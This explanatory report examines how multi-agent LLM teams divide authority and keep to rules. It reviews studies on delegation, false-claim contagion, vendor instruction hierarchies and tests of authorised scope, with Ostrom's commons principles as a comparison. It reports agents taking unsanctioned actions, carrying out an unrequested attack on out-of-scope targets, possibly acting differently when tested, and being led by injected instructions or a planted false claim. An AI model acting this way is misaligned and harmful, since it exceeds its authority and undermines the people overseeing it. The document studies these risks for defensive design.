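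An intermediate setting had the highest average in five of the six cases. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because thirteen of the fifteen settings were intermediate and only two were endpoints. If all fifteen were equally good, an intermediate setting would come first by chance in an average of 5.2 of the six cases.

The sizes of the gaps are more informative. On RBench-T and SMFR, all thirteen intermediate settings beat both endpoints, which would rarely happen by chance. On MMLU-Pro with experience from BBH, the best intermediate setting led by only 1.5 points, and its runs' scores overlapped with those of the decentralised endpoint.

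Even the large gaps are weak evidence about the effect of sharing authority. At 0.0001, the coordinator breaks up the request but sends practically every unit to the centralised system. Moving from 0 to 0.0001 therefore hands over almost no authority, yet accuracy rose in five of the six cases and more than tripled on BBH. Another of the peaks lies at 0.5, where every unit goes to the decentralised system. Only the mathematics peak clearly came from a mixture of the two systems. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that mixing may not have caused the gains and that breaking up the tasks may have contributed. They could not isolate that contribution because the way the system carried out the work and combined the answers also changed.

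The Google DeepMind framework for delegation left open whether splitting a task helps more than the extra handovers hurt. Splitting usually helped here, although these problems have checkable answers and the coordinator passed the results of earlier units on to later ones. On every set of problems, accuracy also varied more from run to run with larger units, which had 1.1 to 4.0 times the variance of smaller ones. A company that values predictability might therefore delegate "find three certified carton suppliers" rather than "keep the East plant supplied".

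### Assigned roles and chosen roles

A hierarchy can also let agents choose their own roles. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared four ways of assigning roles on tasks such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. The scores, which run from 0.25 to 1, come from a pilot with eight agents.

| Arrangement | How agents get their roles | Score |
|---|---|---|
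| Coordinator | One agent assigns all roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents work in a fixed order, read all finished work and choose a role or stand aside | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce the roles they intend to take, then decide | 0.510 |
| Shared | Agents all choose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

In a larger test with 16 agents, the sequential arrangement beat the coordinator by 14 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 12 per cent with both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

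The paper's title overstates these results. In the best arrangement, someone outside the team still fixed the order of work, and the two arrangements without a fixed order did worst. The coordinator was also a weak form of hierarchy, since it only assigned roles at the start and did not review the results. Its agents could not see each other's finished work, while each agent in the sequence could read everything that came before. This access may explain the gain just as well as the freedom to choose a role does. A fairer test would give the coordinator's agents the same information.

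The sequence is also slow. Sixteen agents need up to sixteen steps, while the coordinator's team needs two because its agents work at the same time. Another language model scored every answer, so the results also depend on its judgement.

Dochkina argues that only strong models benefit from choosing their roles. In a looser arrangement with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5 per cent higher with self-chosen roles than with fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 9.6 per cent lower. But GLM-5 gained 12 per cent in the sequential arrangement, so whether a model benefits from choosing its role seems to depend on how structured the arrangement is.

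In Dochkina's tests, scores did not fall significantly between 64 and 256 agents, but these were the simplest tasks, with three to five steps, and about 45 per cent of the 256 agents abstained. The Google and MIT researchers found that the number of turns needed for coordination grows quickly when every agent takes part. Their formula gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, nearly three times as many.

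### What the error figures mean

The most misleading figures in the Google and MIT paper are those for error amplification, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The single agent failed on 53 per cent of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often, but a reader could easily take the first figure to mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often.

The figures are trace-level measures, meaning the researchers estimated from logs, or traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They also defined a task-level measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which the paper reports as roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below gives this ratio, calculated here from the paper's average success rates, which appear to cover only four of the six benchmarks.

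| Structure | Average success | Trace-level amplification | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Independent teams failed about 18 per cent more often than a single agent, while the other structures failed at about the same rate as a single agent. The trace-level measure did not predict success once the researchers controlled for other factors. Errors can add a lot of work for a team without much changing how many tasks it finishes.

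An orchestrator did catch some kinds of mistake. In roughly 16 to 25 per cent of cases, single agents overlooked a fact they had already established. The rate was 24 per cent for independent teams and 8 per cent for centralised teams. The independent teams had little chance of doing better because their final step never compared the answers. A majority vote might have helped.

### How a false claim spreads

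Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked a single false claim through six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. Two frameworks arranged agents in a chain, two in a star around a central agent, and two in a mesh where agents broadcast to each other. The researchers placed the claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it.

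In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the claim, even in some teams with reviewer agents. The claim spread step by step along chains, reached all the workers in a star as soon as the hub accepted it, and reached almost every agent in a mesh within three steps.

Their model borrows from the mathematics of contagion. Let s be the chance that an agent currently relies on the claim, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the same chance for the agents whose messages it reads. In the next round, its chance becomes

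(1 − δ)s + (1 − s)[1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…]

Here β is the chance that one misled agent persuades another in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The fitted β was 0.92 in a chain, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a mesh. Although β is lowest in a mesh, agents there have more links, and one that reads three misled colleagues accepts the claim with probability 1 − 0.63³, or about 75 per cent. The fitted δ was never above 0.025, so agents almost never corrected themselves.

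The model also provides an early-warning test: an error grows at first if βρ > δ, where ρ measures how densely messages connect the agents. The test suits teams whose messages run in loops. In a chain without feedback, ρ is zero, so the test gives no warning, although an error can still travel the whole chain.

Williamson's model of control loss had no realistic figure for how much of an instruction survives each handover. The 0.92 for chains is a rough substitute. If a true instruction passed along as easily as the false claim did, about 72 per cent of it would remain after four handovers.

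The reviewers' failure is understandable, because the false notice was part of an agent's official instructions and a reviewer with no other source had no reason to doubt it. A regional purchasing agent would be in the same position if the orchestrator told it that a supplier had changed its bank account.

### Hubs that contain errors and hubs that spread them

Xie and colleagues' comparison of starting points explains most of the apparent conflict between these results and the benchmark study, where centralised teams had the lowest error amplification. In both star frameworks, an error that began at the hub reached every agent. An error that began with a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of the team in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. Workers receive messages only from the hub, so a worker's error stays contained unless the hub accepts it, in which case it spreads to the whole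 team.

If the purchasing orchestrator and the four regional agents are equally likely to introduce an error, and the lower of the two rates applies, the average error would reach about 28 per cent of the team. The orchestrator's errors would account for 20 of those 28 points. The company would therefore gain most by checking the orchestrator's instructions, even though the regional agents would introduce most of the errors.

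Xie and colleagues tested a defence of this kind. A program between the agents splits each message into claims, compares them with a record of confirmed claims and sends back any that contradict it. In its middle setting, the program looks for outside evidence on uncertain claims only when they come from agents that summarise or decide for others. Across its settings, the defence kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs.

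Timing matters as well. When the researchers corrected the error at the second step, the team had produced one round of work based on it, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth. These counts measure how wasted work builds up, but not whether a late correction is harder to make. It may also be harder to tell what to correct later on, because errors that spread over several rounds obscure their original cause, as Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*.

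### Why a checker needs a second source

Experiments with faulty agents have ranked team structures in opposite orders. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested teams in which some agents had been made unreliable, for example by rewriting their profiles. Accuracy fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 per cent in flat ones and 23.7 per cent in chains. The paper attributes the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that saw different agents' answers to the same question. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models.

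*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that flat teams withstood faulty communication far better than chains or hierarchies. The researchers dropped, delayed, corrupted or shortened messages between agents, rather than making the agents themselves unreliable, in more than 29,000 runs over 100 tasks. Flat teams still completed 53.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for chains and 3.2 per cent for hierarchies.

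Almost all of that difference came from faults that stopped evidence from reaching the agent that checked the work or made the decision. With these faults, flat teams were more than 66 percentage points ahead, because that agent could still get the evidence by another route, while the hierarchies had only one route for passing it up. When the fault affected an instruction or the result of a tool, the structures differed by less than 0.7 percentage points.

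The two experiments therefore rank the structures differently but agree that a second source of information protects a team. Either structure can provide one. The hierarchy in the older experiment gave its top agent several answers to compare, while the one that Zhou and colleagues tested left its checker dependent on a single message. On matched cases, switching to a flat structure rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5 per cent.

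The purchasing company could keep its orchestrator and add the missing route by letting it open suppliers' original quotes as well as the regional agents' summaries. This would matter most when a message is incomplete, such as a quote without its delivery date. Zhou and colleagues found that about a fifth of all failures gave no immediate sign of trouble, but the share rose to 76 per cent when part of a message was missing. A second route does not help if both routes carry the same fault, such as an error in the supplier's own quote.

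### Short tasks and shallow hierarchies

Most of these tasks are short and have a known answer. The financial questions typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. Purchasing goes on for years, and the company may never learn whether a supplier it rejected would have been better. Over that time, a false belief about a supplier could do more damage than in a test that ends after six steps, but people would also have more chances to notice it.

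The hierarchies tested were also shallow. The centralised teams in the benchmark study had one orchestrator above three agents, whereas an instruction in the purchasing company may pass through four handovers. None of the comparisons measured how performance changes as layers are added, so they cannot show whether losses multiply from one layer to the next, as Williamson assumed.

Newer models have overtaken nearly all those tested, and better models can change which structure is best. If a single agent can handle 80 per cent of routine orders correctly, the threshold suggests that a team would add little to that work. But better models do not always remove the benefit of a team. When the Google and MIT researchers tried three newer models with the same score on a general index of capability, the best team beat the single agent by 7 per cent with GPT-5.2, but by 39 and 41 per cent with two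 Gemini 3.0 models.

Almost all the scores measure whether a team finished the task or gave a good answer, and they rarely measure whether it stayed within limits set from above. On most of these benchmarks, a purchasing team that found the cheapest cartons by breaking the company's €1 million supplier limit would get full marks.

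## Tests of whether agents keep to rules from several levels

A purchasing agent that breaks the €1 million supplier limit may have misread the limit, lost track of it, or followed a conflicting instruction from someone else. When instructions conflict, the agent should follow the source that ranks higher in its model's instruction hierarchy. The firms that train the models write these hierarchies, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs.

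### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI (2025) ranks rules and instructions in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition has five levels of authority, which OpenAI calls the chain of command. Root rules come only from the document itself, and nobody, including OpenAI, can override them in a conversation. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age. Below these are the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines, which are default behaviors such as not swearing.

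"Developer" here means a business that builds an application on the model. In the purchasing example, the manufacturer is the developer and OpenAI would be the model's vendor. The head of purchasing is a user when she types a request to an agent.

Root rules are mostly prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic harm or breaking the law. If two of them conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Within the root and system rules, the company can direct its agents as it likes, and its staff can direct them within the company's instructions. A user-level default, such as objectivity, gives way only to an explicit instruction, while a guideline-level default can also give way to context. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the guideline on swearing.

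Web pages, quoted documents and the results of software tools have no authority of their own. If a supplier's catalogue page contains an instruction to ignore rival quotes, the agent should treat it as information and not obey it. A person can delegate authority to such a source, for example by telling the agent to follow the steps on the company's internal wiki. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that models may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if that fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. This lets an agent follow an ordering system's message about which form to use, but an attacker could imitate such a message.

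To apply the ranking, the model should gather every possibly relevant instruction and assign each one the level of its source. It should then drop any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. If the head of purchasing types 10,000 cartons instead of her usual 1,000, the agent has grounds to ask whether the number is a mistake.

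*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a critique of an earlier edition, pointed out that OpenAI had moved all its other rules inside the chain of command, so whoever held the top level could change them. In September 2025 OpenAI separated root from system at the top of the ranking, so its own system messages could no longer change the root rules. OpenAI can still change them by publishing a new edition.

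OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new text groups the rules around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI still sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged from the previous edition. But the rule on controlling side effects moved from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. The practical difference may be small, because users could already authorise particular side effects.

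### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (which OpenAI calls developers) and users. Claude generally trusts them most to least in that order, but the ranking is not strict. Operators can restrict or expand Claude's default behavior and change how much freedom users have, but they cannot turn Claude against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services if a life is at risk.

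Anthropic sets a few hard constraints, such as the ban on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, that apply no matter who gives the instruction. Elsewhere it relies more on trained judgement than on rules. thezvi describes OpenAI's text as a set of duties and rules of action and Anthropic's as an attempt to form a character, and thinks the latest edition of the Spec has probably increased that difference.

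The constitution assigns authority by role, so another AI agent can be Claude's operator or user. When Claude directs sub-agents, it acts as their operator or user, and what they send back is information. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
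| Firm that trains the model | Sets root and system rules | Sets hard constraints and the limits on operators |
| Company that uses the model | May direct the application within those rules | May restrict or expand defaults and users' freedom |
| Person who gives the task | May direct the work within the company's instructions | May adjust behaviour as far as the operator allows |
| Beyond override in a conversation | Root rules | Hard constraints |
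| Web pages and tool results | No authority unless a higher level delegates it | Information |
| Sub-agents | Must work under the same limits as the agent that delegates | Treat the agent that delegates as operator or user |

### One carton order under both rankings

Suppose the head of purchasing tells the East agent to order €4,000 of cartons from the uncertified local firm during the East plant's shortage. The company's standing instructions include the certificate rule for purchases above €1,000 and list no exceptions.

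Under OpenAI's ranking, the company's rule has developer authority and her request has user authority, so the agent should not place the order. The emergency does not change this, because an agent has to stay within its agreed limits even when exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. It should tell her what is blocking the order, and it could prepare the paperwork for someone authorized to waive the rule. Five orders of €800 would satisfy the rule's wording but not its intent. According to thezvi, the new edition also forbids a model from getting around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so the East agent could not ask the West agent to buy the cartons.

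Claude should reach the same result. The certificate rule has an obvious business purpose, and a user, who ranks below the operator, cannot waive it unless the operator has given her that right.

The two texts differ more if the orchestrator tells the East agent that headquarters has waived the rule. Under OpenAI's ranking, the message's authority depends on how the company's software delivers it. A developer message replaces the earlier rule, because the later of two instructions at the same level takes precedence. A user message cannot override the rule, and a tool result has no authority. A programmer's choice of message format could therefore determine who can suspend a purchasing policy. OpenAI reduces this risk by telling models to seek confirmation before costly actions when the origin of an instruction is unclear.

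Under Anthropic's text, the orchestrator's waiver counts only if the orchestrator had the power to waive the rule. Otherwise, the East agent has only a report of a waiver and should check it before doing anything hard to reverse. This protects better against a mistaken or hijacked orchestrator, but the plant still runs out of cartons if nobody at headquarters answers by Thursday.

Because later instructions prevail, it is also hard for a company to bind itself. thezvi discusses an example from the new edition in which a user has told the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. When she asks for a cake, the model reminds her of this and places the order if she confirms. thezvi would let people bind themselves more firmly. A headquarters that fears it will waive the certificate rule in a panic has the same problem and cannot solve it with an instruction at its own level. A plain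 payment program that rejects uncertified suppliers would at least force someone to change the program before paying one.

### How a model learns a ranking

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes an early training method that used two kinds of generated example. In the first, a request such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish was split into three compatible instructions at different levels, and the model learned to satisfy them all. In the second, a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher one, and the model learned to answer as though it had never seen the lower one. The method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to some attacks by up to 63 per cent, but it also made the model refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

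Training of this sort does not guarantee obedience. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company's models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new edition or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in new circumstances. For example, a purchasing agent might seem to have learned to respect company policy when it has only learned to refuse requests that sound suspicious. It would then approve a polite request from the head of purchasing even if it broke the policy.

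OpenAI released a set of test scenarios with that explanation, covering as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. It reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though a little of this is because the older models were tested against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 edition.

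### Benchmarks with conflicting instructions

Independent benchmarks put conflicting instructions at different levels and check which one the model follows. Zhang and colleagues' *IHEval* (2025) contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks, with instructions in the system message, the user's message, the earlier conversation and the output of a tool. Every model tested did much worse when the instructions conflicted than when they agreed. The best open-source model resolved only 48 per cent of the conflicts correctly.

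Those models are now old, but a harder test gave similar scores in 2026. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* used 853 coding and instruction-following tasks with up to 12 levels of authority. Even the frontier models in that study got only about 40 per cent right. Going from four levels to twelve raises the number of pairs that can conflict from six to 66, and a model that misjudges one pair may fail the whole task.

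The purchasing company has seven levels of authority, but their rules reach a model through only a few kinds of message. National law, company policy and the orchestrator's budget might all reach the East agent in one developer message. The vendor's training gives the model no ranking for rules in the same message, so it has to work out their order from the text. The many-tier benchmark is therefore closer to the company's situation than a test with two or four levels, even though its tasks are not about purchasing.

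An agent can score only 40 per cent on these benchmarks and still keep to the rules in most of its work, because the researchers deliberately filled their tests with conflicts and most carton orders contain none. If one order in a hundred contained a conflict, and the agent resolved 40 per cent of the conflicts correctly, it would handle 0.6 per cent of all orders wrongly, or between one and two a day out of 240. Whether the company could tolerate that depends on whether the mistakes concern delivery times or the supplier limit.

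### Company rules in four layers

A company can also write its own ranking of rules, as in *Think Before You Act*, where global rules outrank those for a workflow or a single agent. Situational rules, which apply only under certain conditions, such as a supplier's failure, form the fourth and lowest layer.

Before each consequential action, the agent states what it intends to do and reviews the applicable rules from all four layers. It then reasons about whether the action is allowed and goes ahead, revises its plan or escalates to a person. The agent should escalate if a global or workflow rule forbids the action outright, the action is irreversible, or the agent cannot tell whether the rules permit it. A central server stores the rules and a log of the agent's reasoning, and other software inserts the current rules into the agent's instructions each time. The company can therefore change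 a rule for every agent at once.

The researchers tried this on Flowr, the supermarket supply system, with four scenarios and ten differently worded runs of each.

| Scenario | Right response | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve sales data | Go ahead | 10 of 10 |
| Order $45,000 of goods from a verified supplier | Escalate | 9 of 10 |
| Contact a supplier missing from the register | Revise the plan | 9 of 10 |
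| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Escalate | 10 of 10 |

Only 40 runs were tested, of which 38 were correct. Even if the runs were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 83 and 99 per cent. The runs were rewordings of only four situations, so the success rate in any other situation is even less certain.

The agent escalated in 19 of the 20 runs that called for it, missing one on the $45,000 order. The paper stresses that all 19 escalations were justified. In both of the failed runs, the agent had retrieved the right rules and noticed the difficulty before reaching the wrong conclusion, so showing it the rules more often would not have prevented either mistake.

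The scenarios also contain no conflict between layers. One global rule requires human confirmation of every irreversible action, including purchase orders. A workflow rule requires human approval of orders above $10,000, but this threshold never changes the outcome because the global rule already covers orders of any size. The test shows that an agent can apply compatible rules, which is much easier than what the conflict benchmarks measure. The purchasing company would also gain little autonomy from these rules, because all 240 daily orders would go to the head of purchasing.

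The paper claims that rules work better inside an agent's reasoning than in an outside filter, because the agent can extend them to cases the rules' writers did not foresee. Its evidence is the case of the unregistered supplier, but the writers had foreseen that case, since the rule already bars contact with any supplier outside the register. The researchers compared response times with and without the scheme, but they give no compliance results for agents without it or for agents with an outside filter, so the experiment cannot show which approach is better. They do recommend adding a deterministic check where compliance has to be certain, and cite one such filter, AgentSpec, which prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe code executions in other tests.

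The scheme also has a weakness when combined with a vendor's ranking. All four layers reach the model in the same prompt, so an OpenAI model would give them all developer authority, and only their wording would put the global rules first. If the company later sent a situational rule in a new developer message, that rule could displace a global one, the reverse of what the scheme intends.

### Limits that pass from agent to agent

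For longer tasks, OpenAI requires a "scope of autonomy", an agreement between the user and the agent on which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. The platform can store the scope as a record with fields such as permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost. Every scope needs a timer, and when it runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. An agent may create sub-agents only with explicit authorisation. It must then keep them, and any agents they create, within the same scope and pass on later changes, including orders to stop.

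If "the same scope" means that each sub-agent gets its own copy of the budget, an East agent with a €10,000 limit and three sub-agents could let them spend €30,000 in total. This is the same problem as with the regional supplier cap, one level down. The company needs a shared balance that every purchase reduces, and the payment system can track it more reliably than the agents can.

Changes to the limit are also a problem. If the head of purchasing lowers it at noon, a sub-agent that misses the message will keep using the old one. With hourly renewal, the timer would end the old limit by one o'clock at the latest. More frequent renewal would shorten that period but require more confirmations, which OpenAI warns people can come to give automatically.

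*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) tested a related question on 12 tasks, comparing single agents with organisations of agents in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The organisations' solutions served the business goal better but were less aligned with ethical limits, even though developers had trained the underlying models to be aligned.

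One plausible reason is that division of labour hides the ethical question. An agent that sees a whole plan to raise prices for patients can weigh the profit against the harm, but one asked only to estimate how demand responds to price sees a statistical problem. The result concerns the models' values more than explicit spending limits, and 12 tasks are too few to tell which kinds of organisation have this fault. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a company can trust a team of copies because one agent behaved well in testing.

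To measure the loss of explicit limits, the purchasing company could write a policy with ten checkable limits, pass a task through the orchestrator, a regional agent and a helper, and count how many of the limits appear in the helper's instructions. It could repeat the test with the original policy attached to see how much of the loss comes from summarising. It could also audit the resulting orders to see whether the helper obeyed the limits it received.

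### Tests of authorised scope

Other tests give an agent a task with clear boundaries and record whether it crosses them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its 122 runs of July 2026. All 19 occurred in ten runs, or about 8 per cent of the total. With a sample of this size, the underlying share of runs with at least one such action could plausibly be between 4 and 14 per cent. The ten runs averaged almost two unsanctioned actions each, which suggests that an agent should lose its permissions after crossing a boundary once, until someone has reviewed the case.

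The Institute recorded higher rates for a more capable model in later simulations. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute had switched off one of the model's normal safeguards, OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse. The figures count only completed attacks. A weaker model may try as often and fail, so the higher figure need not mean that Astra was more inclined to leave its scope.

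Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's own tests. OpenAI has not published rates or test conditions, so nobody outside the company can compare this result with the Institute's. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, so the decision is some evidence that it took the results seriously.

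None of these rates applies directly to an agent that buys cartons. Security tests give agents powerful tools and obstacles that encourage workarounds, while a purchasing agent mostly compares prices. A model may also behave better or worse when it recognises a test. The Spec addresses this by requiring models to treat side effects as real even when a task shows signs of being a simulation. Test results would be a better guide to behaviour in deployment if models followed that rule, but testers can't assume they do.

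### Ranking or judgement in unforeseen cases

A ranking determines whose instruction prevails when two conflict. It helps less when no instruction covers the situation, or when following one would defeat its purpose. For example, the rule on certificates was sensible until East had only one certified supplier and three days' stock.

OpenAI argues that even very capable models need explicit rules, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. A model told only to be helpful and safe would make those choices itself, and people would have no text to dispute or amend. A rule can also account for what an agent cannot see, such as other regions' spending with a supplier. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a constitution and case law, in which general principles need explicit rulings on difficult cases.

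Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that rules are more predictable than judgement and harder to argue away, but it generally favours judgement because rules cannot anticipate every situation and can do harm when followed rigidly. Zeng and colleagues describe a similar choice between writing principles down in advance and letting a system learn values from human behaviour. Learning values doesn't require a complete list of rules, but the system can pick up biases in the data. A purchasing agent that learned from past orders might infer that the company cares little about certificates, because rushed buyers used to ignore them.

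Anthropic and OpenAI differ less than this contrast suggests, because Anthropic keeps some absolute prohibitions and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgement where instructions do not explicitly address a situation. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example of how OpenAI limits that judgement. A user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and must instead admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

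Existing tests can't settle which approach is better, because the conflict benchmarks score models against answers that the ranking fixes in advance. They can show that a model fails to follow a ranking, but not whether following it is wise. thezvi makes a similar complaint about many of the new examples in the Spec, where several considerations point to the same answer and so give no guidance on difficult cases. In a fairer test, researchers would collect disputes that arose after a company wrote its rules, ask the people who wrote the rules what they would have wanted, and compare their answers with what the agents did.

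Such a test would have to count both the good orders an agent delays and the bad ones it lets through. Suppose that in 100 unforeseen cases the company would want 80 orders to go ahead. An agent that always stops to ask delays all 80 and lets through none of the 20 bad ones. An agent that uses its own judgement and is right nine times in ten delays only eight good orders but lets through two bad ones. Judgement is better if a bad order does less than 36 times as much harm as a delay. Overpriced toner probably meets that condition, but a payment to a fictitious firm probably doesn't. The calculation holds only if nobody is trying to mislead the agent, since a fraudulent supplier would concentrate on the cases the agent judges worst.

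The risk is smaller if the agent may use its judgement only to stop. Clubic describes another example from the Spec, in which the model may pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but a problem with the bank details is still a reason to halt. Halting by mistake causes a delay, but a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. The purchasing company could give its agents the same freedom to do less than the rules allow, but never more. East would then still need someone with the authority to waive the certificate rule to answer before Thursday.

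## Simulated agent societies with their own institutions

In the tests above, a vendor or a company wrote the rules and the agents only had to follow them. Researchers have begun to simulate societies in which agents write some of the rules themselves. Several of these designs draw on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied common-pool resources such as forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. Many people use such a resource, and whatever one person takes, the others can't use.

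Until the 1980s, many scholars presumed that users could not organise themselves to manage a shared resource, and recommended government control or private ownership. Ostrom studied communities that had managed theirs for a long time. These communities had no specific rules in common, so in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight general design principles that seemed to describe them. The purchasing company's €1 million supplier limit is a small commons, because every euro North spends with the supplier is one that South cannot spend.

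### The evidence for Ostrom's principles

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies and coded 77 cases from them. For each case, they recorded which principles the community met and whether it had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split each of three principles into two. The percentages below are calculated here from their counts.

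| Principle | Success where present | Success where absent | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear rules on who may use the resource | 79% | 8% | 63 |
| 1b. Clear boundaries of the resource | 71% | 36% | 42 |
| 2a. Rules on use that fit local conditions | 80% | 0% | 30 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 92% | 10% | 22 |
| 3. Users can help to change the rules | 74% | 27% | 49 |
| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 76% | 14% | 63 |
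| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 96% | 20% | 38 |
| 5. Penalties that rise with the offence | 65% | 25% | 36 |
| 6. Quick, cheap and local ways to settle disputes | 76% | 25% | 42 |
| 7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to make rules | 68% | 30% | 51 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 68% | 36% | 51 |

Under the eighth principle, which bears most directly on hierarchies, a community organises resource use, maintenance, monitoring, enforcement, conflict resolution and governance in nested layers. In many traditional irrigation systems, for example, the levels of organisation match the branching of the canals. Cox and colleagues believe that Ostrom meant links between users and higher authorities, and they would add links between neighbouring groups.

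This principle has the weakest support of the eight. The evidence fits it in 34 cases and contradicts it in 17, and the association narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.065). The strength of the association is 0.26 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.79 for monitors who answer to the users. Only 11 of the 51 communities had no nested layers, so a few more cases could change the result in either direction.

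The strong result for accountable monitors seems to conflict with the audit experiment in Gujarat, where auditors whom the plants chose and paid falsified their readings. The results probably differ because of who bears the harm. A villager loses timber when a neighbour cuts too much, so each villager wants a guard who is strict with everyone else, whereas a polluting plant loses little from its own smoke and wants a lenient auditor. The company's four agents are more like the plants unless each region suffers when another overspends.

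All these figures are correlations. In one study of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Several scholars also doubt that principles drawn from villages apply to larger systems, which Cox and colleagues did not test.

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases with a stricter test of success that also required no conflict or distrust among users. Successful communities met an average of 8.7 of the eleven conditions, and unsuccessful ones 4.3. Every community that met ten or eleven succeeded. They conclude that success requires clusters of principles and that one can infer very little from the presence of any single principle. Their data are not independent of the earlier review, and only 27 cases had complete information,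 but the finding is a reason not to copy one principle alone. A company that added a layer above its regional agents, without rules that fit each region or monitors the regions trust, would be copying only the principle with the least evidence.

### Institutions written as logic

Before language models, researchers built artificial organisations out of roles, norms and sanctions. A role, such as monitor, carries powers. A norm states what the holder of a role may, must or must not do, and a sanction follows a breach. Designers can also use regimentation, which makes the forbidden action impossible. For example, a payment program that rejects uncertified suppliers uses regimentation, while cutting the budget of an agent that used one would be a sanction. Regimentation suits exact rules whose breach would have serious consequences, while sanctions leave an agent able to break a rule in an emergency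 and answer for it afterwards.

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis treated the sharing of scarce computing resources as a commons problem. Agents in an open system compete and make errors, so the researchers prioritised a lasting way to distribute resources over the best possible distribution. They translated six of Ostrom's eight principles into the Event Calculus, a logic in which events make facts start or stop being true. A program can use the translated principles to work out from a list of events which agents hold which roles and what each agent may do.

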